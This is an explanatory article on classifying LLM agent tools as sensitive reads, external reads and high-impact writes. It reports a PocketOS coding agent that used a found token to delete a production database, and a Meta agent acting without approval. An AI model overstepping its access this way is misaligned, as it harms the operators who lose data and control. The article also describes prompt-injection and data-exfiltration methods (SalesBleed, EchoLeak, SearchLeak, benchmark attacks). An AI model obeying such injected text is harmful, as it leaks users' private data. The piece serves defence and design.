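# Separating sensitive reads from high-impact writes when granting tools to LLM agents

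## Agents, tools and the two kinds of harm

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, such as a database search, a web request or a function that moves money. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which tools it gets and on what conditions. Two kinds of tool use make that decision hard. A high-impact write is a change or outward action that is expensive or hard to undo, such as a payment. A sensitive read is a lookup that returns data some people must not see. Many permission policies restrict writes but not reads, so an agent that is manipulated or makes a mistake can still expose data it was allowed to look up.

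### How an agent works

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agents as models that work for a user by calling tools in a loop. In their example, a user wants a text file containing a short account of an event, based on whatever the user's latest emails say about it. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes the file without the user having spelled out those steps.

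The model produces only text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the Claude models, it "never runs anything on its own". An application built around the model runs the tools. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. For a tool call, the application carries out the operation and sends the original messages, the call and the result back to the model, which then picks its next step. The loop usually ends when the model replies without a tool call. A few tools, including web search and web fetching, run on Anthropic's servers instead, and the application mostly receives details of what ran only afterward.

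OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop for OpenAI's models. It lists today's weather, the account details for a given user ID and a refund for a lost order together as examples of what a developer might give a model access to. The application receives a weather lookup and a refund in the same form, a name plus some arguments, so it treats them differently only if somebody has written a rule to do so.

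Take an online shop that runs its customer support through an agent with eight tools:

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| search_help | Searches the shop's published help articles and returns the matching text |
| read_ticket | Returns one support ticket, including everything the customer wrote in it |
| read_customer | Returns one customer's record: name, contact details, past orders |
| export_customers | Returns the records of many customers at once, as a file |
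| fetch_url | Requests a web address and returns the page |
| add_note | Adds a note to a ticket for the shop's own staff |
| send_reply | Emails a written reply to a customer |
| issue_refund | Pays money back for an order |

A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent calls read_ticket to read the complaint, read_customer to find the order, and search_help to check the returns policy. It then calls issue_refund, tells the customer with send_reply, and leaves a note for staff with add_note. The task didn't require export_customers or fetch_url, but the agent could have called either at any point.

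### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A customer can put any text in a support ticket. Suppose a ticket ends with a line of white text on a white background, telling the support assistant to look up another buyer's address and include it in the reply. If the assistant complies, the shop has suffered an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account on the shop's systems, only a way to get text in front of the agent. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on defences against these attacks, lists data disclosure and a changed recipient for a transfer among the possible results.

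*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why a model would follow instructions in a stranger's text. Models are useful because they follow instructions in plain language, but they cannot reliably distinguish between instructions from different sources. The developer's rules, the user's request and the fetched web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

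The bank Bunq had a version of this problem in its app. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by Blue41, a security firm that worked for the bank and sells this kind of protection. The testers sent €0.02 with instructions in the transfer's description field. When the recipient later asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description along with the amounts, and the model could treat it as a command. The result was a personalised phishing attempt inside the bank's app. Attackers are also trying this method on the open web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push visiting agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

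Agents need to let outside text change what they do, so training cannot simply remove the habit. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a tool's documentation is outside text that is supposed to have this effect. An agent asked to summarise one issue in a software project may also find that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly decide to read that one too. The researchers compare this to programs that load new code while running. Web browsers confine such code and track where it came from, but agents have no dependable equivalent of either safeguard. Training does lower the risk, but a guard that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, and an attacker can search for those failures. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition to attack agents, which found the weakness across model families.

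### Misuse without an attacker

An agent can also do damage when nobody is trying to trick it. SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* describes an accident at PocketOS. The company's coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch in the staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. The agent then used a broadly scoped access token to send a single request to Railway, the database's host. That request deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in under ten seconds.

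Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that one request could do so much damage because the agent had found a long-lived token on disk and Railway's API ran deletions immediately, with no way for users to undo them. The company's dashboard, by contrast, gave users 48 hours to reverse the same action. Railway later recovered the data.

Accidents can also expose data. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes an agent at Meta that gave inaccurate advice and acted without approval. For about two hours, employees had unauthorized access to sensitive company and user data. The entry's summary is machine-written and gives little detail about the mechanism, so it is weak evidence of how such exposures happen, but the events it describes can be explained without an attacker.

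The cause of a bad tool call matters less than one might expect to whoever grants the tools. If the PocketOS agent's token had lacked permission to delete the production database, the database would have survived whether the agent was confused or hijacked.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Integrity fails when someone or something wrongly changes data or acts on the world, as in the PocketOS deletion. Confidentiality fails when someone learns what they should not, as in the Meta exposure.

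The distinction is older than language models. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, divided security violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification of it and unauthorized denial of its use. Deleting a database is arguably both modification and denial, but this makes little difference when granting tools because the same call causes both. Saltzer and Schroeder also note that an intruder can change information without seeing it. At PocketOS, for example, the agent deleted the company's data, and the deletion didn't disclose any of it.

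*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes an attack that leaked data without doing any damage. It exploited SalesBleed, a set of flaws that the security company Zenity found in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. Many companies that use Salesforce have a public web form where potential customers can leave their details, which go straight into the company's customer database. An attacker submitted such a form with instructions hidden in it. When an agent later processed the new record as part of its normal work, it followed the instructions and queried the database for company names and deal sizes. The data then left through DNS, the system computers use to look up web addresses, bypassing a Salesforce control meant to stop leaks through outbound links. The attacker did not have to log in or get the victim to click anything. Zenity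 reported the flaws in June, and Salesforce finished fixing them on August 18.

The attack did not need to change any deal or account. Someone inspecting the database afterwards would have found every figure correct, and a rule requiring approval for each edit or deletion would not have stopped the leak. The researchers noted that the hidden text could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach", which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The size of the possible leak therefore depended on how much the agent could read. The leak also required untrusted text coming in and a channel leading out, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta when combined with access to private data.

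Saltzer and Schroeder open with an example that reverses the usual policy for LLM agents. In an airline's booking system, a human reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but he may not print the passenger list. The airline wants requests for that list, such as one from the police, to go to the right level of management first. The system therefore allows the writes and restricts the sensitive read. That was the right choice for this airline, which could presumably tolerate a wrong booking more easily than a passenger list in the wrong hands.

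### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two old ideas from computer security bear directly on which tools an agent should hold.

Saltzer and Schroeder define least privilege as the rule that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Their example is the military's need-to-know rule, which restricts reading. Least privilege has therefore covered reads from the start, and a policy that restricts only writes applies it incompletely.

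A developer can work out an ordinary phone app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. An agent takes its task from the user's request, and the next request may be a different task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but it needs no other access to GitLab or the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs the comment box. They consider it an open research problem to work out the right permissions from such requests while untrusted text is already in the conversation. They also reviewed 11 real attacks on agents and marked which principles each one violated. Those that violated least privilege include the theft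 of data through Microsoft Copilot and the leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin, both failures of confidentiality.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's short 1988 piece *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler kept statistics on its own use in a system directory, so the operators gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One day a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because it had permission to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

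Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the operators for writing statistics and the user for writing output, and had no way to keep them apart. The user supplied only the name of the billing file, and the compiler used the operators' permission to overwrite it. In his experience, patching the access rules did not help much, because each new allowance opened holes in programs that had been secure and each new restriction broke legitimate ones. He favoured a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, and did not have one.

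The shop's support agent is in the compiler's position because it holds the shop's authority over customer records and refunds but acts partly on tickets that strangers write. The same confusion can also happen with reads, which Hardy's story does not cover. In SalesBleed, the person who filled in the form had no right to see any deals, but the agent used its own access to look them up for that person.

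Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, call LLM agents "confused deputies by construction" and apply least privilege to the list of tools the model sees. They argue that an agent that only has to summarise an email should not have access to tools for sending, forwarding or deleting email while it reads a message that an attacker may have written. Their system hides such tools until a trusted source, such as the user's confirmation, authorizes the action. It also rates every read-only tool as low risk and shows it without authorization, so a tool that returns a help article gets the same label as one that returns a customer's home address. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their system does not prevent injections that manipulate low-risk tools.

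## What stays exposed when only dangerous writes are blocked

The simplest safeguard against a dangerous tool is a static block, which forbids the tool by name in every case. If the online shop barred its support agent from issue_refund, hidden text in a ticket could no longer make the agent pay out money. But the agent also couldn't refund customers with broken kettles, and it could still look up any buyer's address. In *NetInjectBench*, Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026) measured both problems in network operations, the work of keeping an organisation's computer network running.

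### The test

Network engineers diagnose faults by reading tickets, alerts, logs, chat messages and runbooks (written procedures for common problems). An agent that helps them must read the same material, and an attacker may have written some of it. In each of the benchmark's 130 scenarios, a model receives a genuine task from an operator, one piece of such text and a list of tools. The run ends after the model proposes a single tool call. The six tools are mock-ups, so no call touches a real network.

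| Tool | What it does | Class |
|---|---|---|
| get_telemetry | Returns measurements such as delay and packet loss | Low-risk read |
| fetch_logs | Returns system logs | Low-risk read |
| search_runbook | Returns written procedures | Low-risk read |
| query_topology | Returns the network's internal structure, or which services depend on which | Sensitive read |
| open_incident_ticket | Records a problem or passes it to someone else | Low-risk write |
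| apply_config_change | Changes the configuration of the network or a service | High-impact write |

A low-risk read returns information that would harm no one if it leaked, and a low-risk write makes a small, internal change that is easy to undo. The topology tool changes nothing, but its map of the network would help an intruder decide where to go next.

Forty of the scenarios are ordinary work with no attack. Another 40 contain a weak attack, a blunt instruction to ignore policy or skip approval. The 40 strong attacks appeal to someone's authority, for example by claiming that a manager has already approved the change or that an emergency runbook update overrides the normal procedure. In the last 10 scenarios, the right action is a configuration change with a valid approval on record. Shayoni and colleagues included these because without them, a defence that refuses every dangerous call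 would look perfect.

The evaluation ran 80 scenarios on each of three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), for a total of 240 attacked instances. The main measure was the unsafe tool-action rate, the share of completed runs in which the action finally executed was unsafe. The evaluation also scored whether that action was useful for the operator's task and counted overblocking, the refusal of safe and useful calls.

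### Seven ways to run the agent

In the first setting, the application executes whatever the model proposes. Three others change only the prompt. "Prompt-only safety" adds a statement that the text is untrusted and that high-impact tools need trusted approval. Self-Reminder adds a short repetition of this after the text. Spotlighting puts markers around the text and adds an instruction to treat everything between them as evidence only. A fifth setting, the Two-Pass LLM Judge, sends the proposed call back to the same model with the operator's task and a general tool policy, but without the text that may contain the attack.

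The last two settings don't rely on a model's judgement. One blocks every call to apply_config_change, which the paper calls a static allowlist. The other uses a policy gate, which is code outside the model that checks a proposed tool call against trusted facts before the call runs. In a real organisation, those facts could come from the change-management system, where staff record which changes they have approved.

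The gate lets a configuration change through only if all of these hold:

- the change has approved status
- its maintenance window, the period agreed for making it, is open
- the proposed tool is the approved one
- the target device is the approved one
- the configuration patch, meaning the edit itself, is the approved one
- the record has a change request number.

If anything is missing or doesn't match, the gate runs a harmless action instead, trying fetch_logs first, then get_telemetry, search_runbook and open_incident_ticket. Writing in a ticket that the boss has signed off does not change the approval record. Shayoni and colleagues assume that an attacker may know the gate's rules but cannot edit the approval data. If somebody can edit it, the gate cannot distinguish a forged approval from a real one.

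### The totals

Without a defence, the models acted unsafely in 198 of the 240 attacked instances. The strong attacks succeeded in 117 of 120.

| Setting | Unsafe, all attacks | Unsafe, weak attacks | Unsafe, strong attacks | Useful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.50% | 67.50% | 97.50% | 16.67% |
| Prompt-only safety | 25.63% | 13.45% | 37.82% | 72.69% |
| Self-Reminder | 21.67% | 10.83% | 32.50% | 75.00% |
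| Spotlighting | 18.33% | 8.33% | 28.33% | 77.50% |
| Two-Pass LLM Judge | 10.00% | 5.00% | 15.00% | 84.58% |
| Static block | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% | 94.17% |
| Policy gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 99.17% |

The prompts helped a lot, but unevenly. With Spotlighting, Llama acted unsafely in 1 of 80 attacks and Qwen in 39. Testing the prompt only on Llama would not have revealed how often Qwen acted unsafely.

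The static block wrongly refused all 30 approved changes, while the undefended agent, the agent with the safety prompt and the policy gate each carried out all 30. The block still looks close to good enough on the figures above. It even scores well on usefulness, because the application falls back on a sensible lookup whenever the block refuses a change. Shayoni and colleagues did not run the other three settings on approved changes. The judge could not see the approval records, so it might well have refused some of them.

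Under attack, the gate blocked 198 calls, the same number the undefended agent had got wrong, and no unsafe action remained, so it cannot have blocked any safe calls there. Shayoni and colleagues also tested the gate by itself with damaged approval records. They made ten versions of each of the 10 approved changes: one valid, six with a single fault, such as the wrong device or an expired window, and three with two faults. The gate allowed the 10 valid versions and blocked the other 90.

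This result is good evidence that the gate's code works as its designers intended, but weaker evidence of how well the gate stops attackers. None of the 240 attacks came with a valid approval record, so a correctly written gate was bound to refuse every unapproved change. The paper is fairly open about this and presents the result as showing enforcement only if the approval data is sound.

### Reads and writes counted separately

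The undefended agent's 198 unsafe actions consist of 186 configuration changes and 12 topology reads. The static block removed all the changes but none of the reads, which make up its remaining 5%.

| Setting | Unsafe where the attack aimed at exposing sensitive information | Unsafe in all other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 of 12 (100%) | 186 of 228 (82%) |
| Prompt-only safety | 11 of 12 (92%) | 50 of 226 (22%) |
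| Static block | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 228 (0%) |
| Policy gate | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0 of 228 (0%) |

(Two of Mistral's runs with the safety prompt produced no valid output, hence 226.)

The overall rate is an average weighted by the number of attacks of each kind in the benchmark. For the static block, that is 228/240 × 0% + 12/240 × 100% = 5%. The 5% therefore depends mostly on the decision to aim one attack in twenty at information. If half the attacks had targeted the topology tool and the models had complied just as readily, the same policy would have scored 50%. An attacker who learns that the agent cannot change configurations has a strong incentive to target information instead.

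The safety prompt leaves nearly the same gap as the static block, and its wording may be the reason. It told the models that high-impact tools require trusted approval and that they should not follow instructions in the text. As Shayoni and colleagues summarise it, the prompt had no matching rule for sensitive reads. The effect is clearest in Llama, the most cautious of the three models. With the prompt, it failed only three times in 80 attacks, and the published totals add up only if all three failures were topology reads.

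Spotlighting did little better on the reads. The paper's paired comparison with the static block implies that 10 of the 12 stayed unsafe, but its per-model figures allow at most nine, so one of the two tables must contain a small error. The judge did better. Its per-model totals imply that it stopped at least seven of the 12, so a check on the proposed call can catch reads that a warning in the prompt does not.

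Two more unsafe actions occurred in the benign scenarios. Both still occurred under the static block, which refused nothing in those scenarios, so they were almost certainly topology reads rather than configuration changes. Two in 120 is a low rate, but every unsafe action the undefended agent took without being attacked seems to have been a read.

### How much weight the read result can bear

Because the sample is small, 12 failures in 12 instances give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 100% for the failure rate (a later section explains the calculation). Even that interval is too narrow, because the 12 instances come from only four scenarios, each run once on three models. Counting only the four scenarios as independent cases lowers the bottom of the interval to about 51%.

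The uncertainty is about how often a model proposes the harmful read. Regardless of sample size, a static block on apply_config_change has no effect on query_topology, so read attacks will succeed as often against an agent with that one tool blocked as against an undefended agent.

Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, and all three are much smaller than the models companies now use for agents. A current model would probably comply less often, so 100% compliance is a poor forecast for it. But the static block would still let through any unsafe reads it proposed.

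The gate failed on none of the 12 read attacks, but a sample that small is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 24%. Shayoni and colleagues report an upper limit of 1.58% for the gate, but that figure pools all 240 attacks, 228 of which did not involve reads. Pooling makes the gate's read protection look better tested than it is, just as it made the static block look better.

The paper sets out the gate's rule for writes in enough detail to copy, down to the change request number, but for reads it mentions only "sensitive-read constraints" and never explains what they are. The approval data it lists (status, window, tool, device, patch, request number) all describes configuration changes, and it is not obvious which of those facts would show that an engineer may see the network map. Anyone rebuilding the gate from the paper would have to invent the rule for reads.

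The benchmark also has no set of approved sensitive reads to match the 10 approved changes that exposed the static block on writes. Engineers sometimes need the topology, but a gate that refused every call to query_topology, which would also be a static block, could have scored the same zero. The gate's rate of overblocking on legitimate sensitive reads is therefore unknown.

Finally, the scenarios are synthetic and stop after one call. The scoring counts an unsafe topology read as harm without tracking where the data goes next. In a real deployment, the result might reach only an operator who is entitled to see the network, in which case little has gone wrong. A leak occurs when the data reaches an outsider, and a one-call test cannot show how easily that happens.

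### Leaks from an assistant that could not send email

Researchers showed in 2025 and again in 2026 that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could leak data to outsiders. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the earlier case. Copilot could read any email or file that its user could open, but it could not send email on its own. An outsider with no account at the company only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, confidential material from the employee's files and messages could reach the outsider's server without the employee clicking anything.

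Copilot could not send email, which is the kind of limit a write-focused policy would set, but the data still got out. It left in a web request that the employee's own software made while displaying Copilot's answer. That request was an external read, a lookup whose request itself reaches an outside party, and someone sorting tools into "reads" and "writes" could easily class it as harmless. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Researchers at Aim Labs reported it privately in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May. Nobody has found evidence that attackers used it.

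The 2026 case is an even clearer example because the product involved mainly searches. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's emails, meetings and stored files for the user and has all of the user's read permissions. The victim had to click once, on a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot then followed instructions in the link, searched the victim's mailbox, and produced an answer that sent what it found to the attacker's server. The demonstration extracted an email's subject line, which matters because subject lines often contain login codes. Varonis argues that the attack could also have reached salary records, acquisition plans and meeting notes, which is a reasonable inference from the permissions.

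Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) uses the standard scoring system for software flaws, and rates the effect on confidentiality as high and the effects on integrity and availability as none. Microsoft still rated the flaw critical overall. It listed no known exploitation and said it had already fixed the problem for all users. As with SalesBleed, an approval step for writes would not have been triggered, because Copilot ran a search, as it is designed to do.

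These were demonstrations by security researchers, so they don't show how often such leaks happen to real companies. They do answer the objection that only small, old models without serious defences would fail the way the benchmark found. EchoLeak got past filters that Microsoft already had in place against injected instructions.

On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click, all found at the security company Cato Networks. According to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), an unread email was enough to start each attack. Microsoft patched the three flaws between September 17 and November 15, and Cato knows of no affected customers. One attack again leaked data when Copilot's answer was displayed, and it needed no write tool. Another abused Copilot's ability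 to run code. In the third, Copilot saved an ordinary office document with the confidential data inside a link, and the data left the company when Microsoft's background software later processed the file. Saving a document is a write, but a list of dangerous tools would be unlikely to include it.

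## Sorting tools by what they read, change and send

A list of dangerous tools would have missed most of the Copilot leaks. Sorting a catalogue of tools well takes four questions about each one:

- What data can it return?
- What does it change?
- Does the request or the result reach an outsider?
- Can someone undo the effect, and at what cost?

The answers should describe the worst call the tool accepts, because an attacker won't stick to the usual one. The shop's read_customer normally looks up whoever wrote the ticket, but if it accepts any customer number, it can return any customer's address.

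### From four questions to five levels

| Level | Data returned | Change | Reaches an outsider | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk read | Harmless if disclosed | None | No | Nothing to undo |
| Sensitive read | Some people must not see it | None | Not by itself | Not once the data leaks |
| External read | Any | None intended | Yes, through the request | No |
| Low-risk write | Usually a confirmation | Small and internal | No | Easily |
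| High-impact write | Usually a confirmation | Large, or an outward action | Often | At high cost or not at all |

Some tools belong to two levels. A credit check returns private financial data and sends a person's name to an outside agency, so it should follow the rules for both sensitive reads and external reads.

Whether someone can undo a change often depends on the system around the tool. At Railway, deletion through the API was a high-impact write, while deletion through the dashboard was reversible and much less serious. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), which describes software for running agents under permission rules, gives deleting, overwriting, sending and publishing as examples of irreversible side effects. Sending and publishing destroy nothing, so a search for destructive tools can easily miss them.

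The common label "read-only" describes only whether a tool changes anything. The shop's search_help, read_customer and fetch_url could all be labelled read-only, although read_customer returns private data and fetch_url sends a request to whoever runs the web address.

### Permission systems that already grade reads

Google already grades the permissions that apps request, including permissions to read. An app that wants to use someone's Gmail account has to ask for named permissions called scopes. From least to most strict, Google classes these as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted, and it requires more checks of the app for stricter classes. Permission to send email is sensitive. Permission to read the whole mailbox is restricted, and so is permission to see only labels and headers. An app that stores restricted data on servers, or transmits it, must also go through a security assessment.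 Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts read-only access to Google Drive in the same class as full access.

Google also sorts permissions to view Gmail messages into all three classes, according to how much they cover. An add-on (a small program inside Gmail) needs only a non-sensitive scope to view messages when the user interacts with it. Viewing messages whenever the add-on is running requires a sensitive scope, and viewing the whole mailbox requires a restricted one.

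Google uses these classes to decide how closely to vet an app, not whether an agent should be allowed to make a particular call. The classes are based on how much data an app can access, so sending ranks below reading even though a sent email can't be recalled. A shop that copied this ranking would underrate the risk of `send_reply`.

Two of the ready-made permission policies in AWS, Amazon's cloud service, could be described as "read-only". ReadOnlyAccess, last edited in May 2026, lets an agent both list and read the files in a company's storage. The narrower ViewOnlyAccess is meant for people who need to see which resources exist and how they are set up, without opening the data inside. Neither policy is meant for making changes, but an agent that checks whether the company has encrypted its storage needs only ViewOnlyAccess.

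Even the ReadOnlyAccess policy restricts reads from Secrets Manager, where companies keep passwords and keys. Its holder can list and describe the secrets but not retrieve their values.

### Labels from names and schemas

AWS writes much of ReadOnlyAccess as patterns of verbs, such as every operation starting with "Get", "List" or "Describe". A short program can sort an agent's tools the same way, marking get, list and search as reads and create, update and delete as writes. CapLite, which the next section covers, uses a verb rule. This method takes little work and catches the obvious writes, but a verb doesn't show who may see the result. AWS could allow every "Get" operation for stored files but had to leave that pattern out for stored passwords.

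The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools, and a client, the application running the agent, lists and calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, includes two example tools that a verb rule would handle badly. The list_users tool returns every user's name and email address, but it would count as a harmless read under the verb rule. The execute_sql tool accepts any database query, so you can't tell from its name whether a call will look up data or delete it.

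A tool's schema, the formal description of its inputs and outputs, can help classify it. The schema for list_users declares an "email" field, which a program could flag as personal data. But MCP makes output schemas optional, and a free-text field can hold anything. The shop's read_ticket might declare only a "message" field, and customers type their addresses, phone numbers and occasionally card numbers into it.

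Someone who knows the data should therefore check the labels by hand. This takes an afternoon at most for the shop's eight tools. It gets harder with hundreds of tools from several suppliers, especially because MCP lets a server change its set of tools over time. The safe default is to treat a new or altered tool as both a sensitive read and a high-impact write until someone has reviewed it.

### Labels by attribute

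A single label forces a tool into one box. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, give each tool five separate ratings instead. Their framework, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a central set of rules decides what each program may do. The ratings are:

- **Object:** whether the tool acts on the local machine, an external service or a physical device such as a door lock
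- **Action:** read, write or execute, where "execute" covers things like sending a message or making a payment
- **Sensitivity:** low, moderate or high, according to the harm the operation can do
- **Privacy:** general or personal, according to what the result contains
- **Integrity:** trusted or unfiltered, according to whether the result could contain hidden instructions.

The paper labels reading Gmail messages as high sensitivity with a personal result, and sending one as moderate sensitivity with a general result. Google ranks the two in the same order. The paper's ranking depends on how the criteria are worded, though. Its appendix defines high sensitivity by irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to someone's safety, which leaves unclear where reading a mailbox belongs. The instructions for the model that assigned the labels add reading private data to the list.

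SEAgent's rules then combine the ratings. One rule denies a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered data from an external tool led to it. Another denies sending email after a highly sensitive tool has returned personal data. With these and two other rules, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions, fell from 39.14% to zero. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly stopped none of those that needed one or two tools and 5.13% of those that needed three or more.

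That 5.13% was two tasks. Both were stopped because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which was rated "unfiltered", before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest rating Wikipedia as trusted. This would remove the false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could put instructions in it.

The shop would have a bigger problem if read_customer counts as highly sensitive and personal, because the email rule would then stop the agent from answering any customer whose record it had just read. The shop couldn't use the published rule as it stands, but it could write a narrower one, since SEAgent can ask the user instead of refusing and its rules can check arguments such as the recipient's address.

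The zero also depends on correct labels. To find out how hard it is to label tools correctly, Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators independently label 80 tools. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Rating | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 |
| Integrity | 0.92 |
| Action | 0.89 |
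| Privacy | 0.87 |
| Sensitivity | 0.77 |

The model and the humans agreed least about sensitivity, which both of the rules above rely on. For example, the model rated the sensitivity of a tool for opening web pages as low, while the humans rated it moderate because the tool could lead users to phishing sites. Ji and colleagues recommend that a model label the tools first and a person correct the labels. They used the human labels wherever the two differed.

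The humans weren't always right, however. They rated the result of TerminalExecute, a tool that runs commands on a computer, as general, while the model rated it as personal. The model's label looks better because a command can print a private file. Under the human label, the email rule would not stop an agent from emailing such a file after printing it. The rule about unfiltered external data would still stop the agent if its instructions had come from an outside source such as a web page, but not if it had made a mistake.

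### The Model Context Protocol's hints

MCP lets a server describe its own tools through annotations. If these annotations were accurate and complete, people deploying agents would have little left to classify. In a March blog post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained what the four behavioural hints mean and what a client should assume when one is missing.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
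|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy things, not only add them | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with an open-ended set of outside entities | True |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as able to make destructive changes and reach the outside world. This is cautious, but many servers ship without annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

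The current specification, dated July 28, 2026, requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. During the design of the hints, the project's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the March post, in practice most clients trust any server the user has installed.

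A client can still act on an unknown server's hint that a tool is destructive, because little is lost if the hint is wrong. But someone needs to check a hint that a tool is read-only before relaxing any rule.

Accurate hints can be a problem too, because none of the four covers how sensitive a tool's output is. The MCP project maintains an example server for developers, and olaservo (2026), in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, added hints to all 18 of its tools. One tool returns all of the server's environment variables, which on a real system often include passwords and access keys. Its hints mark it as read-only, non-destructive and closed to the outside world. These hints are all correct under their definitions, but a client that skips confirmation for read-only tools would run the tool without asking anyone. Some suppliers encourage clients to skip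 that confirmation. *Tool Annotations*, documentation from the sales-software company Outreach, describes read-only tools as "safe to auto-approve".

Suppliers can interpret openWorldHint in different ways, so it doesn't reliably show whether a tool contacts outsiders. The Model Context Protocol documentation for C# programmers gives web search as an example of an open world and memory access as an example of a closed one. Outreach marks all its tools as open-world because they contact Outreach's own backend. Under that interpretation, the hint can't distinguish a lookup in the customer's own sales records from a request to a stranger's website. SEAgent's "external" rating has the same weakness, since it covers reading one's own Gmail. The risk of a leak depends on whether the request can reach someone who isn't entitled to the data in it.

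destructiveHint could also fail to flag a refund or an email. The Model Context Protocol project advises server authors to set it to false for operations that only add something. A refund adds a payment and an email adds a message to someone's inbox, so an author could reasonably mark both as non-destructive, although neither is easy to reverse.

The project's maintainers know about several of these gaps. By March 2026 the project had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including one on trust and sensitivity that people at GitHub and OpenAI co-wrote after running into the problem in production. A Model Context Protocol interest group is also considering annotations on tool results, which could describe the data a particular call returned. Even complete annotations would not enforce anything, and according to the March post, client developers should keep their real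 safety guarantees in deterministic controls.

### Tools that are easy to mislabel

Tools that both read and write are hard to classify under any scheme that gives each tool one label. Ji and colleagues labelled 80 tools, including one called EpicFHIRManagePatientRecords, whose action rating is "write". Someone who looked only at that rating would guard against wrong edits to medical records and forget that the tool can also disclose them. The tool's separate privacy rating, "personal", makes that risk visible. Where the deployer controls the code, it is better to split such a tool in two, so that an agent that only needs to read records cannot edit them. Gmail's scopes allow this separation, since an app can request permission only to read, permission only to send, or one broad scope that covers both.

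A query can have side effects. AWS's ReadOnlyAccess lets its holder receive messages from SQS, a service that programs use to pass work to each other. Receiving a message hides it from the other programs for a while, so an agent that reads a queue of new orders could delay their processing. The shop's fetch_url carries a similar risk, since some links cancel a subscription or confirm a booking as soon as anyone opens them. A tool's name and description don't reliably reveal these effects, so whoever labels the tool has to check what its code does.

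A tool's sensitivity can also depend on its arguments. An execute_sql call can return the price list, return every customer's address, or delete the orders. A fixed label has to cover the worst of these, so the tool counts as both a sensitive read and a high-impact write, even when it is only used to check a price. SEAgent uses fixed ratings, partly because an attacker may be able to manipulate the arguments. Developers can instead replace the general tool with several narrow ones, each running a query they have written in advance. A tool that can return only prices can then be labeled low-risk, and the agent may never need the others.

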